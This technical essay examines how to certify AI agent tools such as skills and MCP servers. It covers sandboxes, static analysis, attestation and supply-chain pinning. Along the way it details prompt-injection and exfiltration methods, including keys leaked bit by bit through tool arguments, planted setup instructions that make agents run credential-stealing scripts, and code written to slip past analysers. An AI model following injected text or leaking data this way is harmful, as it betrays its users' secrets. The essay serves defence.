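Users often care most about the properties below, but almost no useful tool can be proved to have them, because some caller can break them. Rice's theorem isn't the main obstacle, since a property that is undecidable in general may still be provable for a particular tool.

A tool's code does not ensure that callers use it for its intended purpose. An email tool that delivers meeting notices can also deliver threats. A proof that the tool sends exactly the text it is given to exactly the recipient it is given is equally valid in both cases.

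A proof also can't show that a tool's description won't mislead the model. A checker can test whether the argument names in the description match the code and whether the listed permissions cover the tool's effects. But whether the wording misleads depends on the model reading it, and any text could be misread by some possible model. How often real models misread a description has to be measured.

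Agents usually call tools to help decide what to do next, so a guarantee that a tool's output can't steer the agent's later actions would be useful but would usually defeat the purpose of the call. For example, the calculator's 397.8 may determine whether the agent approves an invoice. A proof that a web-fetching tool returns every page unchanged also proves that it passes on any instructions injected into those pages.

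Whether a tool's action is harmless depends on facts outside the tool. Deleting a folder called `old_backup` may free disk space on one machine and destroy the only copy of a family's photographs on another.

### The confused deputy

Containment can hold while a caller uses a tool's permissions to do something the caller has no right to do. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about this from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler could write in SYSX, the operating system let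 it overwrite the billing records.

A containment certificate for the compiler would have been valid throughout, because the compiler wrote only where it had permission. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong when Tymshare granted the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, its customer and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because some customers might have a legitimate file in SYSX and the list of sensitive files would keep changing.

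In Hardy's solution, the customer passes the compiler a capability, which in this older sense means a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer with no right to change the billing file has no such reference to pass. With this design, the compiler writes debugging output only to files its caller may write, whoever the caller is, and a proof could establish this. The same design would help with a document tool that logs in as an administrator and opens whatever file the model names.

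The model is also a deputy, since it acts with the user's authority while reading text from strangers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), calls language models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Hardy's solution helps less here. A programmer can specify in the compiler's code which reference to use for each output, but a model with access to both a mailbox and a web form chooses between them based on everything it has read, including an attacker's text. Giving the model fewer references limits the damage, but doesn't ensure that it uses the ones it has as the user intended.

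### How much a call can leak

If a tool can't prevent a leak completely, a certificate may still be able to limit its size. Imagine a tool that sets the colour of a lamp in a window and accepts only 16 colours. An attacker who can see the lamp has planted text that makes the model reveal a 256-bit encryption key from its context. Each call can convey

log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

The model divides the key into 64 groups of four bits and shows one colour for each group. After 64 calls the attacker has the whole key, although every call was valid and the tool worked correctly.

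*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives the general rule. If a program's output depends only on a secret, and every value of the secret is equally likely, the leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. A sequence of *n* lamp colours has 16^*n* possibilities, so it can leak at most 4*n* bits.

Smith warns that repeated queries can leak less in total than the sum of their individual leaks. Testing a password guess and asking whether a secret number is above a guess each leak one bit by this measure. But *k* password guesses can divide the possible secrets into at most *k* + 1 groups, while *k* well-chosen comparisons can divide them into 2^*k*. Four bits per call is therefore a maximum, and a caller reaches it only with an efficient code. Under the for-every-caller test, the certifier must assume that the caller has one.

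The attacker may not need all 64 calls. By Smith's formula, the chance of guessing the key on the first attempt after *n* calls is 16^*n* / 2^256. After 54 calls this is 1 in 2^40, which leaves about 1.1 trillion candidates. An attacker who can test guesses on a computer could try them all. This calculation leaves out anything the attacker may learn from the timing of the colour changes.

If the tool accepts free text, the limit almost disappears, because only the maximum length of the text restricts what a call can carry. One call can carry a 256-bit key in 64 ordinary characters.

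### A bound that omits the arguments

Metere claims a general limit of log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits per call, where |*D*| is the number of declared permissions and the extra 1 stands for a refused call. The lamp tool needs one permission, so the limit would be log₂ 2 = 1 bit per call, or 64 bits for 64 calls. Those calls actually leak 256 bits, so the bound is wrong.

The derivation uses a function that reduces each call to the name of the permission it needs, or to "refused". Metere then applies the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. This correctly shows that the function's output reveals at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits. But the host carries out the whole call, including its arguments, so the person watching the window sees the lamp's colour, which reveals much more than the fact that the agent used its lamp permission.

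A correct bound has to count the arguments. If permission *d* allows *A*(*d*) different arguments, the limit per call is

log₂(1 + Σ *A*(*d*)),

where the sum runs over all permissions in *D*. For the lamp this gives log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, slightly more than 4 because it includes the refused call. The result equals Metere's bound only if every permission allows exactly one argument.

In Metere's example, the skill that summarises web pages has three permissions once the operator adds permission to write to the cache. The claimed limit is then 2 bits per call, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 128 calls. But if the model can choose the web address, it can put the whole key in the address of a single request, where anyone with access to the receiving server's logs can read it.

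Metere mentions summarising or redacting arguments, but as a way to reduce the leak below the claimed limit. Without some restriction on arguments, the limit doesn't hold. The mistake doesn't affect the containment theorem, which doesn't use the limit, but it could mislead an operator into thinking that a skill with network access can leak a key only very slowly.

### Redesigning tools so that more properties pass

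An author can often replace a property that fails with a narrower one that passes. For example, instead of accepting any recipient and any text, an email tool could accept only a calendar event and a new time, and fill in a fixed template like the one Doshi and colleagues suggest. A certificate could then show, for every caller, that the tool writes only to the event's attendees and includes only the event's title and the new time. But if the model can rename the event first, the title becomes a free-text argument.

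Restricting a tool's output limits how much it can steer the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a system in which the agent can question an isolated language model about untrusted text. The system forces the answer into a chosen format, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. If the agent asks only whether an email requests a refund, an attacker who wrote the email can influence the answer by at most one bit and can't add an instruction. But the answer can still be wrong, and a wrong answer can do a lot of harm if it alone is enough to release a payment.

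Limiting the number of calls helps only if the limit doesn't reset while the secret is still in use. With ten calls per session, the lamp could leak 40 bits each session, so an attacker could collect the key in seven sessions. Keeping the secret from the caller is safer. Hamlen and colleagues discuss a rule that a program must behave as if a secret file didn't exist. No gate can enforce this rule by watching the program, but the system can rewrite the program so that every directory listing omits the file. Similarly, a host can keep an encryption key out of the model's context and use it only inside a tool that never returns it.

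Reversible operations provide a substitute for harmlessness. No certificate can show that deleting a file will do no harm, but a file tool can move files to a holding area instead of deleting them. The certificate would then state that, for every state *s* of the files and every operation *a*,

undo(*a*, *a*(*s*)) = *s*.

The user can reverse any sequence of calls by undoing them in reverse order. This holds for every caller only if the tool has no operation that empties the holding area, because some caller would use it. Undoing works only for changes to the user's own files, since nothing can retrieve a secret once an outsider has read it.

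A spending cap such as "this tool never pays more than 500 a day" can also hold whatever the model does, provided that neither the model nor another tool can reset the running total. A promise that the tool pays only genuine invoices would fail this test. If the owner reviews the payments every 30 days, a hijacked agent can lose at most 15,000 through this tool between reviews. A lower cap would reduce that figure, but it would also block more payments the owner wants made.

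## How much of a tool's code the analysis covers

A proof of containment is reliable only if the analysis behind it finds everything the tool's code can do. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes SkillFortify, a program that analyses skills and MCP configurations before installation and comes with a soundness theorem. Bhardwaj built both the program and the benchmark that tests it, published the paper in March 2026, and revised it in August.

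### How SkillFortify infers access

SkillFortify describes a skill's access with one level for each of eight resources: the file system, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. The levels are

NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN,

where ADMIN adds the right to grant or revoke access for others. The analyser searches the skill's text and code for certain features, and each one raises a resource to at least a given level.

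| What the analyser finds | Lowest level it infers |
|---|---|
| A web address | Network: READ |
| An HTTP method that changes data, such as POST or DELETE | Network: WRITE |
| A shell command | Shell: WRITE |
| A reference to an environment variable | Environment: READ |
| Keywords for reading or writing files | File system: READ or WRITE |
| A call to another skill | Other skills: WRITE |
| Keywords for database access | Databases: READ or WRITE |

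No rule lowers a level, so one pass over the skill is enough, even if the code contains loops. The published rules don't cover the clipboard or the browser.

SkillFortify then compares the inferred levels *I* with the declared levels *D*. The skill passes if *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*) for every resource *r*. Suppose a weather skill declares only READ access to the network, but its script also reads a password for the weather service from an environment variable. The analyser infers READ for the environment, but the declared level is NONE, so SkillFortify reports a violation.

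If the author adds the missing permission, the skill passes. It could then send the password to any server by putting it in the address of a download request, because download requests count as reading. Metere's permissions are more informative because they name the server or the path. Either comparison also needs a declaration, which most published skills lack.

### What the theorem leaves out

The soundness theorem states that if SkillFortify reports no violation, then in every run of the skill, every access to a resource *r* at level ℓ satisfies ℓ ≤ *D*(*r*). The proof joins two inequalities:

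ℓ ≤ *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*).

SkillFortify checks the second one directly. The first holds only if the analyser detected every access. The supporting lemma shows that the analyser assigns a high enough level when the code matches a pattern, but it doesn't show that every access matches a pattern.

Some rules also seem too weak for the code they do match. A shell command raises only the shell level, although the command may start a program that contacts a server. As published, the rules would let a skill use the network this way while its network level stays at NONE.

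Bhardwaj is open about the main limit: the implementation is sound "with respect to *the operations it extracts*". It extracts declared commands, environment variables, web addresses and embedded blocks of code, and it doesn't trace how the code runs. Consider this script:

```
address = open("server.txt").read()
requests.get(address)
```

If a script contacts a server whose address is in another file, the analysis doesn't extract that operation. It also misses commands that a script assembles from text fragments at run time. Bhardwaj treats such cases as outside the theorem rather than as counterexamples to it. That is consistent, but the theorem then covers much less than "every run" suggests, because an attacker can choose to write the script in these ways. An analyser that was sound in the usual sense would report that the first script could contact any server.

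SkillFortify covers even less of the code for MCP servers. It reads the configuration file that specifies how the host starts the server, including the command, its arguments and the server's environment variables. If the command downloads a package and runs it, the configuration contains none of the package's code.

### What the 540 test skills show

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 program-generated skills, half of them malicious. The set contained equal numbers of Claude Code skills, OpenClaw skills and MCP configurations. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and none of the benign ones. It caught 87 of the 90 malicious skills in both the Claude Code and OpenClaw formats, but only 76 of the 90 malicious MCP configurations (84.4%), which often consist of one short command with no surrounding text. Twelve of the 20 misses were skills whose only malicious feature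 was a deceptive name, which nobody can detect without a list of legitimate names.

One of SkillFortify's rules checks for data encoding combined with an outside server, a sign that a skill may be secretly sending data out. Bhardwaj expected this information-flow analysis to find attacks that simple patterns miss. It fired 44 times but added no detections, because the patterns had already caught those skills. No attack in the benchmark was spread out enough to require the analysis, so it may still be useful elsewhere.

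These detection rates don't test the theorem, because malice and containment are different properties. A skill can steal passwords while staying within its declared permissions, and a harmless skill can break containment by using a cache file it didn't declare. Also, pattern matching alone found all 250 of the detected skills. Testing the theorem would mean taking skills that passed the comparison, running them on many inputs, and checking for undeclared access. None of Bhardwaj's seven experiments does this.

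SkillFortify would probably also score lower than 92.6% against new attacks, because the malicious skills imitate 13 types of attack that Bhardwaj took largely from the same incident reports as the detection patterns.

The absence of false alarms is even less informative, since the generator made the benign skills free of anything malicious. Pandey and colleagues found that about a fifth of the real listings they studied were benign but had high or critical exposure. SkillFortify treats a download piped into a shell as a critical finding, yet many legitimate skills install software this way. Bhardwaj acknowledges that skills from real installations would be a harder test, and that a sound analysis should be expected to raise some false alarms.

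Even a low false alarm rate would matter because malicious skills are rare. SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate still extends to 1.4%. Liu and colleagues confirmed about 160 malicious skills per 100,000. If a registry of 100,000 skills had 160 malicious ones and the false alarm rate were 1.4%, SkillFortify would catch about 148 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 1,400 benign ones.

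### Code an analyser cannot read

A better analyser would handle the script above, but ordinary scripts contain harder problems. Python and JavaScript programs can build code as text and then execute it, or choose a function by a name computed at run time. An analyser can sometimes work out the possible values, but usually not if the text comes from a user or a server.

Skills also run binaries, and a script analyser can read only their file names. When Pandey and colleagues ran their listings in a sandbox, they recorded bundled or downloaded binaries running in 480 cases. Necula and Lee certified machine code, but their longest program had 47 instructions.

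A skill's scripts may also need other packages, called dependencies. Of the 2,871 listings that declared dependencies, 2,830 left at least one version unspecified. The analyser then has no fixed code to read, and the package may change after the review. Even with fixed versions, a ten-line script may import a library with thousands of lines, some of them already compiled.

An analysis can stay sound by assuming that any code it can't read could do anything, as Metere's design does for `eval` and for programs outside the skill. But a skill that uses either then passes only if it declares every permission, in which case the user learns nothing from the certificate. This rule would affect many useful skills because they run shell commands. Skills that start only their own scripts could still pass without declaring every permission, but those that call compilers or media converters generally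 could not.

Running the tool and watching what it does covers even less of its code. Although half the listings could reach a shell, Pandey and colleagues saw shell calls in only 518 of them, about one in twelve, because a single session runs few of a skill's code paths. One family of listings included a setup script that writes permanent settings for the agent. No other file in those skills mentioned the script, so the test runs never started it. An analyser that reads every file might find it.

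### A language restricted for checking

A system can accept only programs written in a language designed for analysis, instead of analysing arbitrary scripts. Linux does this with eBPF, a descendant of the Berkeley Packet Filter that Necula and Lee used for comparison. Users can load small eBPF programs into the kernel. Before accepting one, the kernel's verifier follows every path through it to check that it stops and uses memory safely, without needing a proof from the program's author.

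The verifier still has to approximate. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes *u* bytes, where 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800. The second starts at byte *u* and takes at most 800 − *u* bytes, so it ends no later than byte

*u* + (800 − *u*) = 800.

The program is safe, but the verifier tracks the ranges of the start and length separately and doesn't record how the two values are related. Each range is 0 to 800, so the verifier calculates a range of 0 to 1,600 for their sum and rejects the program.

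Satisfying a strict verifier creates extra work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes developers who split up working code or rewrote standard library functions to get programs past the eBPF verifier. Rejections are also hard to diagnose, because the error message marks where the verifier stopped, which may be far from the cause. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026), a language model repaired 22 of 75 rejected programs on its first attempt, and 38 when it also received a better indication of the cause. Developers of agent tools would probably have similar trouble with a strict analyser.

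### Bugs in the verifier

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 eBPF flaws from 2016 to 2025, mostly from records of kernel repairs. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 were in the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code, and 1,851 were in the runtime, which includes the kernel functions that eBPF programs call. These are counts of repaired flaws, and many may never have been exploitable.

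One of the verifier's flaws involved a function that returns either a pointer to memory or zero. The verifier should have forbidden arithmetic on such a pointer until the program had tested it for zero, but its list of forbidden cases lacked this new type of pointer. An attacker's program could copy the pointer, add 1 to the copy, and then test the original. On the path where the original was zero, the verifier recorded the copy as zero too, when it was actually 1. Attackers could use this mismatch to read and write memory anywhere in the kernel. An analyser for agent tools would have the same weakness if its table of library functions were missing an entry.

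The runtime flaws, which make up two thirds of the total, also matter for certificates, because a correct proof about a program's own code would not prevent errors in the kernel functions the program calls.

A program can also satisfy every rule and still do harm. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted. The worst bug copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary programs for each file name it processed. The verifier can check that the destination has enough room, but it can't determine where the copied text ends. The 1996 packet-filter policy similarly allowed reads past the end of some packets.

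### Proofs return to the kernel

In 2025, proof-carrying code came back to the kernel as a remedy for the verifier's false alarms. Sun (2025), in the patch proposal *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, keeps the verifier but lets the user supply a proof when it gets stuck. Let *P* be the conditions that hold on the path the verifier is following, and *C* the safety condition it couldn't confirm. The kernel sends out the formula

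*P* ∧ ¬*C*,

which says that the program reaches this point and the access is unsafe. An ordinary program outside the kernel proves that the formula can never be true, and the kernel checks the proof. In the buffer example, the proof shows that the start and length add up to 800. With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The program that finds the proofs has more than 500,000 lines, but the kernel has to trust only a checker of about 5,000.

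Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker while trying to describe it formally. The kernel didn't check some proof steps, so it accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied, and some rules of arithmetic were wrong. They forged certificates that would let unsafe programs past a safety check. Several of the bugs were out-of-bounds memory accesses, although Sun's tests had reported no memory errors.

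Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid certificates. It rejects the forgeries and runs 1.3 times as fast as the original. The kernel's safety still depends on the correctness of the verifier that writes the formula, the compiler, and a description of how the kernel's own functions behave. If the formula is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't show that the code is safe.

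*Rex* avoids the separate verifier by having developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of the Rust language. A small runtime handles what the language can't guarantee, such as stopping a program that runs too long. This shifts trust to the Rust compiler and the runtime, much as the safe-language approach did in 1996.

### Tools that start with no access

Containment doesn't require any analysis of the code if the environment gives the code no way to exceed its permissions. WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, originally designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and can reach the outside world only through functions that the host gives it. Under WASI, a standard set of such functions, a module starts with no access to files or the network and receives only what the host grants. If *G* is the set of operations the host grants and *E* the set of effects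 the module can have, then

*E* ⊆ *G*

for any module whatever, provided that the runtime works correctly.

Limiting a module's access works even on code that defeats static analysis. The script with its address in another file can't contact a server unless the host allows it. A calculator needs no outside access, so a reverse shell hidden in it couldn't open a connection. Even `eval` is much less dangerous, because the code it runs has the same limited access as the rest of the module.

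Microsoft's Wassette runs agent tools in this way. An agent can download a WebAssembly component from a registry and use it as an MCP tool (Microsoft, *Introducing Wassette*, 2025). In Microsoft's demonstration, the user asks for a summary of a blog post, and the component that fetches web pages can't load the post until the user grants access to that website's domain. The tool can still misuse any website it is allowed to contact.

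Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that authors must rewrite existing MCP servers as WebAssembly components, which is the main drawback. AI coding tools could do much of that work, and Microsoft is exploring this.

*AgentBound* (2025) describes a sandbox for MCP servers that enforces a list of permissions, which software can generate with 96.4% accuracy. In one test, a malicious server read the user's private login key but couldn't send it anywhere because the sandbox blocked its network access. If the list omits a permission the tool needs, the tool stops working and someone notices, but an unnecessary permission goes unnoticed. The sandbox also can't stop attacks that stay within the application, such as tricking a server into running an attacker's database command.

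*Governed MCP* (2026) runs the agents themselves in WebAssembly. An agent can reach the system only through 18 functions, of which 15 go through a policy check and three only look up information. A person can review 18 functions but could hardly review everything a Python script might call. The argument for safety still assumes that the WebAssembly compiler isolates programs correctly, and it isn't a formal proof of the whole system. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs MCP tools in WebAssembly and also analyses their behaviour at run time.

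A sandbox seems a better way to contain agent tools that have their own code than proving facts about arbitrary scripts. Many experts can examine the sandbox's single runtime, which removes the need to analyze every tool. Proofs would still be useful for properties a sandbox doesn't provide, such as correct results or a spending cap.

Tools that depend on the shell benefit little. If the host lets a WebAssembly module run arbitrary shell commands, the module regains nearly all the access that the sandbox took away. Skills that contain only text don't benefit at all, because there is no module to confine. Taneja and Weber found that 50 of the 144 commands their agent ran while following skills were types of action that appeared nowhere in the skill's document. The agent runs such commands itself, so only restrictions on the agent's shell would contain them.

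## Whether the certified version is the one that runs

An analysis or review covers one copy of a tool, but the user's machine may run a different one. A certificate applies to particular bytes, so changing one line of a script can invalidate the certificate. The 1996 kernel avoided this problem by checking each proof against the copy of the program it then ran. With agent tools, however, an author edits a skill in a repository, a registry lists it, a reviewer reads one version, and thousands of hosts download it at different times, often along with packages and web pages from other sources.

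### Tying a certificate to a file

A hash function turns a file *f* of any length into a short fingerprint H(*f*), which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. The certificate states that the file with fingerprint *h* has a certain property. The host computes H(*f*) for the file it is about to run and accepts the certificate only if H(*f*) = *h*.

Using a hash to identify the certified version assumes that nobody can make two different files with the same hash. Otherwise, a dishonest author could make a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash, submit the harmless one for certification and ship the other. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts. Git, the version-control system behind most skill repositories, has traditionally used an older function, SHA-1, and researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Git now detects the known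 attack, but SHA-256 is a better choice for certificates.

A skill is a folder, so the host has to hash every file, list the hashes beside the file names, and hash the list. Adding, deleting, or editing a file then changes the final hash. The host should hash a copy that neither the agent nor other tools can alter, and run that copy.

Other mechanisms connect the hash to people and dates. A pinned version records the exact version a reviewer approved. A signature links a hash to the holder of a key. A transparency log is a public list of such signatures that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. The log stores its entries as the leaves of a binary tree in which each parent node contains a hash of its two children. To show that an entry is among the *n* in the log, the log supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, which the host uses to recompute the hash at the top of the tree. For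 a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the certified one | Nobody can make two files with the same hash |
| Pinned version | A reviewer approved this version | The host compares what it received with the pin |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved this hash | Nobody has stolen the key, and the signed version isn't an old one with known flaws |
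| Transparency log | The approval is on public record | Someone watches the log, and everyone sees the same log |

A log makes it hard to secretly give one victim a special version, because the host will refuse any version that isn't listed. But the log only makes a bad entry visible, so somebody still has to notice it.

Some plugins have none of these protections. Red Hat (2026) warns that plugin updates can arrive without a pinned version or a hash, so a user who reruns the installer gets whatever the repository contains at that moment. A shared package format would be a good place to require both. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Anysphere and Vercel published one, Agent Plugins 1.0, for skills and MCP configurations, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

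### Pins that nobody checked

In September 2026, the security firm AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the plugin version a marketplace had pinned, but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin without the user doing anything.

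According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the flaw can be fixed with one line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent checks which version is actually on disk and stops if it isn't the pinned one. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix, and Google had decided against one because it was retiring Gemini CLI. The two fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real. Only AIR claims that it left millions of agents vulnerable, and AIR sells products that it says were not affected.

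The same mistake could defeat a certificate. If a host looks up the certificate for the pinned hash but then runs whatever files arrived, a valid certificate for harmless code will let harmful code run. A host that analyses the files it received, as Metere's does at start-up, is much less exposed, because any substituted code has to pass the analysis.

### Skills that changed after people trusted them

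Even a host that checks every pin has to decide whether to accept a new version. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the history of the skills with 1.7 million downloads that were cloned from those for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. By 5 July 2026, the clones were collecting installs on the registry skills.sh and were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker changed them so that agents following their instructions would run a program that stole credentials, but the listings kept their names and install counts.

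The 1.7 million figure overstates the number of victims because it isn't a count of unique users and is the sum of the counts for several skills that refer to one another. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the campaign affected.

The same attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. Vercel and Microsoft removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, which suggests that the delay was in noticing them.

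A pin would have protected people who installed a clean copy before 11 July, but not those who came later, perhaps attracted by the high counts, because the first version they saw was already malicious. A certificate would have protected both groups at first, since the altered skills had new hashes, which no certificate covered. However, the attacker could have requested a new certificate, and an analysis of scripts would have missed the change because it was in the skills' written setup instructions.

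By AIR's own figures, outsiders could also have taken over the repositories behind 925 skills used by 134,000 agents. Such a takeover leaves the skill's name, listing and update channel unchanged, so the host needs evidence about the new files themselves.

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from anyone's computer. TechRadar notes that people who had installed the malicious skills had to delete them by hand. Pinning can prolong the problem, because a host that never updates will keep running a bad version. The host therefore also needs to regularly check a revocation list, which contains the hashes of versions it must no longer run.

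### A skill that never changed

AIR demonstrated in June 2026 that a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. Its skill offered to build web pages and sent the agent to setup documentation on a site that AIR controlled (The Hacker News, 2026). The documentation was harmless at first, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR later replaced the documentation with instructions that made agents run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

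AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The weakness is better established, because other researchers had demonstrated it independently. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill's public record and found that the file was still available in September and contained no malicious lines. Most of its instructions were ones a good author might write for any new software library.

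The skill's hash would still have matched, and any signature or log entry would have remained valid. An author can avoid this by copying the documentation into the skill's folder, so that the hash covers it. Alternatively, the skill can list the hash of each outside page, and the host can reject a page that no longer matches. Neither method works for pages that have to stay current, such as lists of exchange rates, so the host has to treat those as untrusted input.

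### Tools on someone else's server

A hosted MCP server sends the user's machine only the tool's description and replies, so the machine has no code to hash. Nik Kale, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, points out that a provider can change the server's behavior weeks after a review without invalidating the signature on the reviewed package.

Kale proposes a proxy that checks three things on every call: that the tool is the one the agent originally accepted, that the server contacts only the addresses it declared, and that the reply has the declared format. The second check requires access to the server's network connections, which users don't have when the provider hosts the server. They can still check the tool's description and the format of its replies, but neither would change if the server began keeping a copy of every request.

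Suppose a hosted tool reads invoices and returns the total. The user wants to know that the certified program produced the total and that the provider kept no copies. Remote attestation, which relies on special hardware in the server, can help with both. It works like this:

1. The server's processor loads the program into a protected area of memory that the provider's other software can't read.
2. The processor hashes what it loads. The result, *m*, is called the measurement.
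3. The user's host sends a new random number *r*, so that the provider can't reuse an old answer.
4. The program creates an encryption key pair inside the protected area. The processor signs *m*, *r* and the public key *k* with a signing key that the chip's maker vouches for.
5. The host checks the signature and *r*, and compares *m* with the measurement named in the certificate. If everything matches, it encrypts the invoices so that only the program holding the private half of *k* can read them.

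Attestation lets a user rely on a certificate when the program runs on a machine they have never seen. If the certificate shows that the program stores nothing and contacts nobody, and the measurement shows that this program is running, then the provider should have no way to keep the invoices. Without such a certificate, attestation would confirm only that a particular program is reading the invoices, and that program might forward them to an advertiser.

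The measurement normally covers only what the processor loaded at the start. A program that later downloads code or passes text to `eval` can behave differently under the same measurement, so the certificate has to rule out both. The provider might also restart the program with old saved data. For a payment tool with a spending cap, that could reset the running total to an earlier value unless the tool can independently confirm that its records are current.

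Processors with this feature are widely available to rent. The protection typically slows ordinary computation by a few percent, and more if the program moves a lot of data in and out. Making the tool's measurement reproducible from its source code probably takes more effort.

The main weakness is physical access. In 2025, academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from Intel server hardware, which let them forge reports. Chip makers generally don't promise that their hardware will resist such attacks. If the provider rents its machine from a large cloud company, the user has to trust that company to control access to its buildings. If the provider owns the machine, the party the user distrusts has physical access to it.

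### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof of computation doesn't depend on the hardware. The server receives an input *x* and returns a result *y* with a proof that

*y* = *F*(*x*),

where *F* is the certified program. The host can check the proof much faster than it could run a large *F* itself, and it needs no trust in the provider to do so.

To make the proof, the server records each step of the computation and encodes the record as polynomials. Certain equations between the polynomials hold everywhere only if every step followed the rules. The host can check each equation at one random point, because two different polynomials of degree at most *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the point is chosen from *q* possible values, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*q*, which is 1 in 2^98 when *d* = 2^30 and *q* = 2^128. Practical systems combine several such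 tests and add cryptography that prevents the server from changing its polynomials after it learns the test point.

Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds, but producing one with the general-purpose systems available up to 2025 took very roughly ten thousand to a million times as much computation as running the program. At a factor of 100,000, a call that takes 10 milliseconds needs about 17 minutes of processor time to prove. Many machines can share the work, and the computation required has been falling quickly, so proofs may soon be reasonable for a small calculation that authorises a large payment. They are a poor fit for tools that an agent calls hundreds of times an hour or that run a large language model themselves.

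The proof also covers only the result. The server has to read the invoices to add them up, and it could send copies to anyone and still return a correct total with a valid proof. Some encryption schemes let a server compute on data it can't read, but they are very slow too. For private data, attestation is currently more practical, even though it relies on hardware. Running the tool locally is better still if the provider will release the code.

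Neither method ensures that the server's own data is accurate. For example, a currency converter can prove that it used the rate table whose hash it published that morning, even if a rate in the table was wrong.

### When a new version needs a new proof

If a certificate is bound to a tool's exact bytes, correcting a spelling mistake in a comment invalidates the certificate. How much work a new one takes depends on what changed.

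| What changed | What has to be done again |
|---|---|
| A script | The analysis, or a check that the old proof still fits the new code |
| Only SKILL.md | A review of the text; a proof about the scripts still holds |
| A dependency | The analysis, unless the new version provably meets the same contract |
| The declared permissions | The comparison with the code and with local rules |
| The host's safety policy or its rules for library functions | A check of every installed tool, even though no tool has changed |

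Until the new certificate arrives, the host can usually keep running the old version. Trent advises turning off automatic updates wherever the verification step is incomplete, and The Hacker News recommends pinning versions and rechecking a skill whenever anything changes. Waiting is a sensible default for new features but can be dangerous for security fixes. If an update to a calculator skill replaces `eval` with a safe parser, the host remains exposed to the flaw for as long as it runs the old version.

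If an urgent fix isn't certified yet, the host could run it in a sandbox with no more permissions than the old version had, and ask the user before any irreversible action. If the tool can't work under those limits, switching it off temporarily is probably safer than running either version. The host should also record which version it last accepted and refuse older ones with known flaws, because their certificates and signatures may still be valid.

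A waiting period before each update takes less work than a proof, but it helps only if someone is examining new versions in the meantime. Waiting one day would have avoided both of the malicious PyPI packages, but not the skills that stayed up for three weeks.

Users of a hosted tool can't stay on the old version unless the provider keeps it running. With attestation, an update to the program changes the measurement, so the host can refuse to send data until a matching certificate exists. The provider would have to run both versions during the changeover. Without attestation, the host may have no way to tell that the provider has updated the tool.

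## What agents do with a tool's written instructions

A host can confirm that it has exactly the files a certificate covers, but this doesn't show what the agent will do after reading them. A certificate for a text-only skill would be reliable only if agents followed the text closely and responded to it the same way each time.

### Why prose has no fixed meaning

No rules fix what a model does with SKILL.md, so the best available description is a probability distribution,

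P(*a* | *d*, *m*, *h*, *c*),

where *a* is the sequence of actions the agent takes, *d* the document, *m* the model and its version, *h* the host, and *c* everything else in the conversation. A new model, a different host or another installed skill can change the actions while the document stays the same. Even with all four fixed, two runs can differ, because models usually choose their words partly at random.

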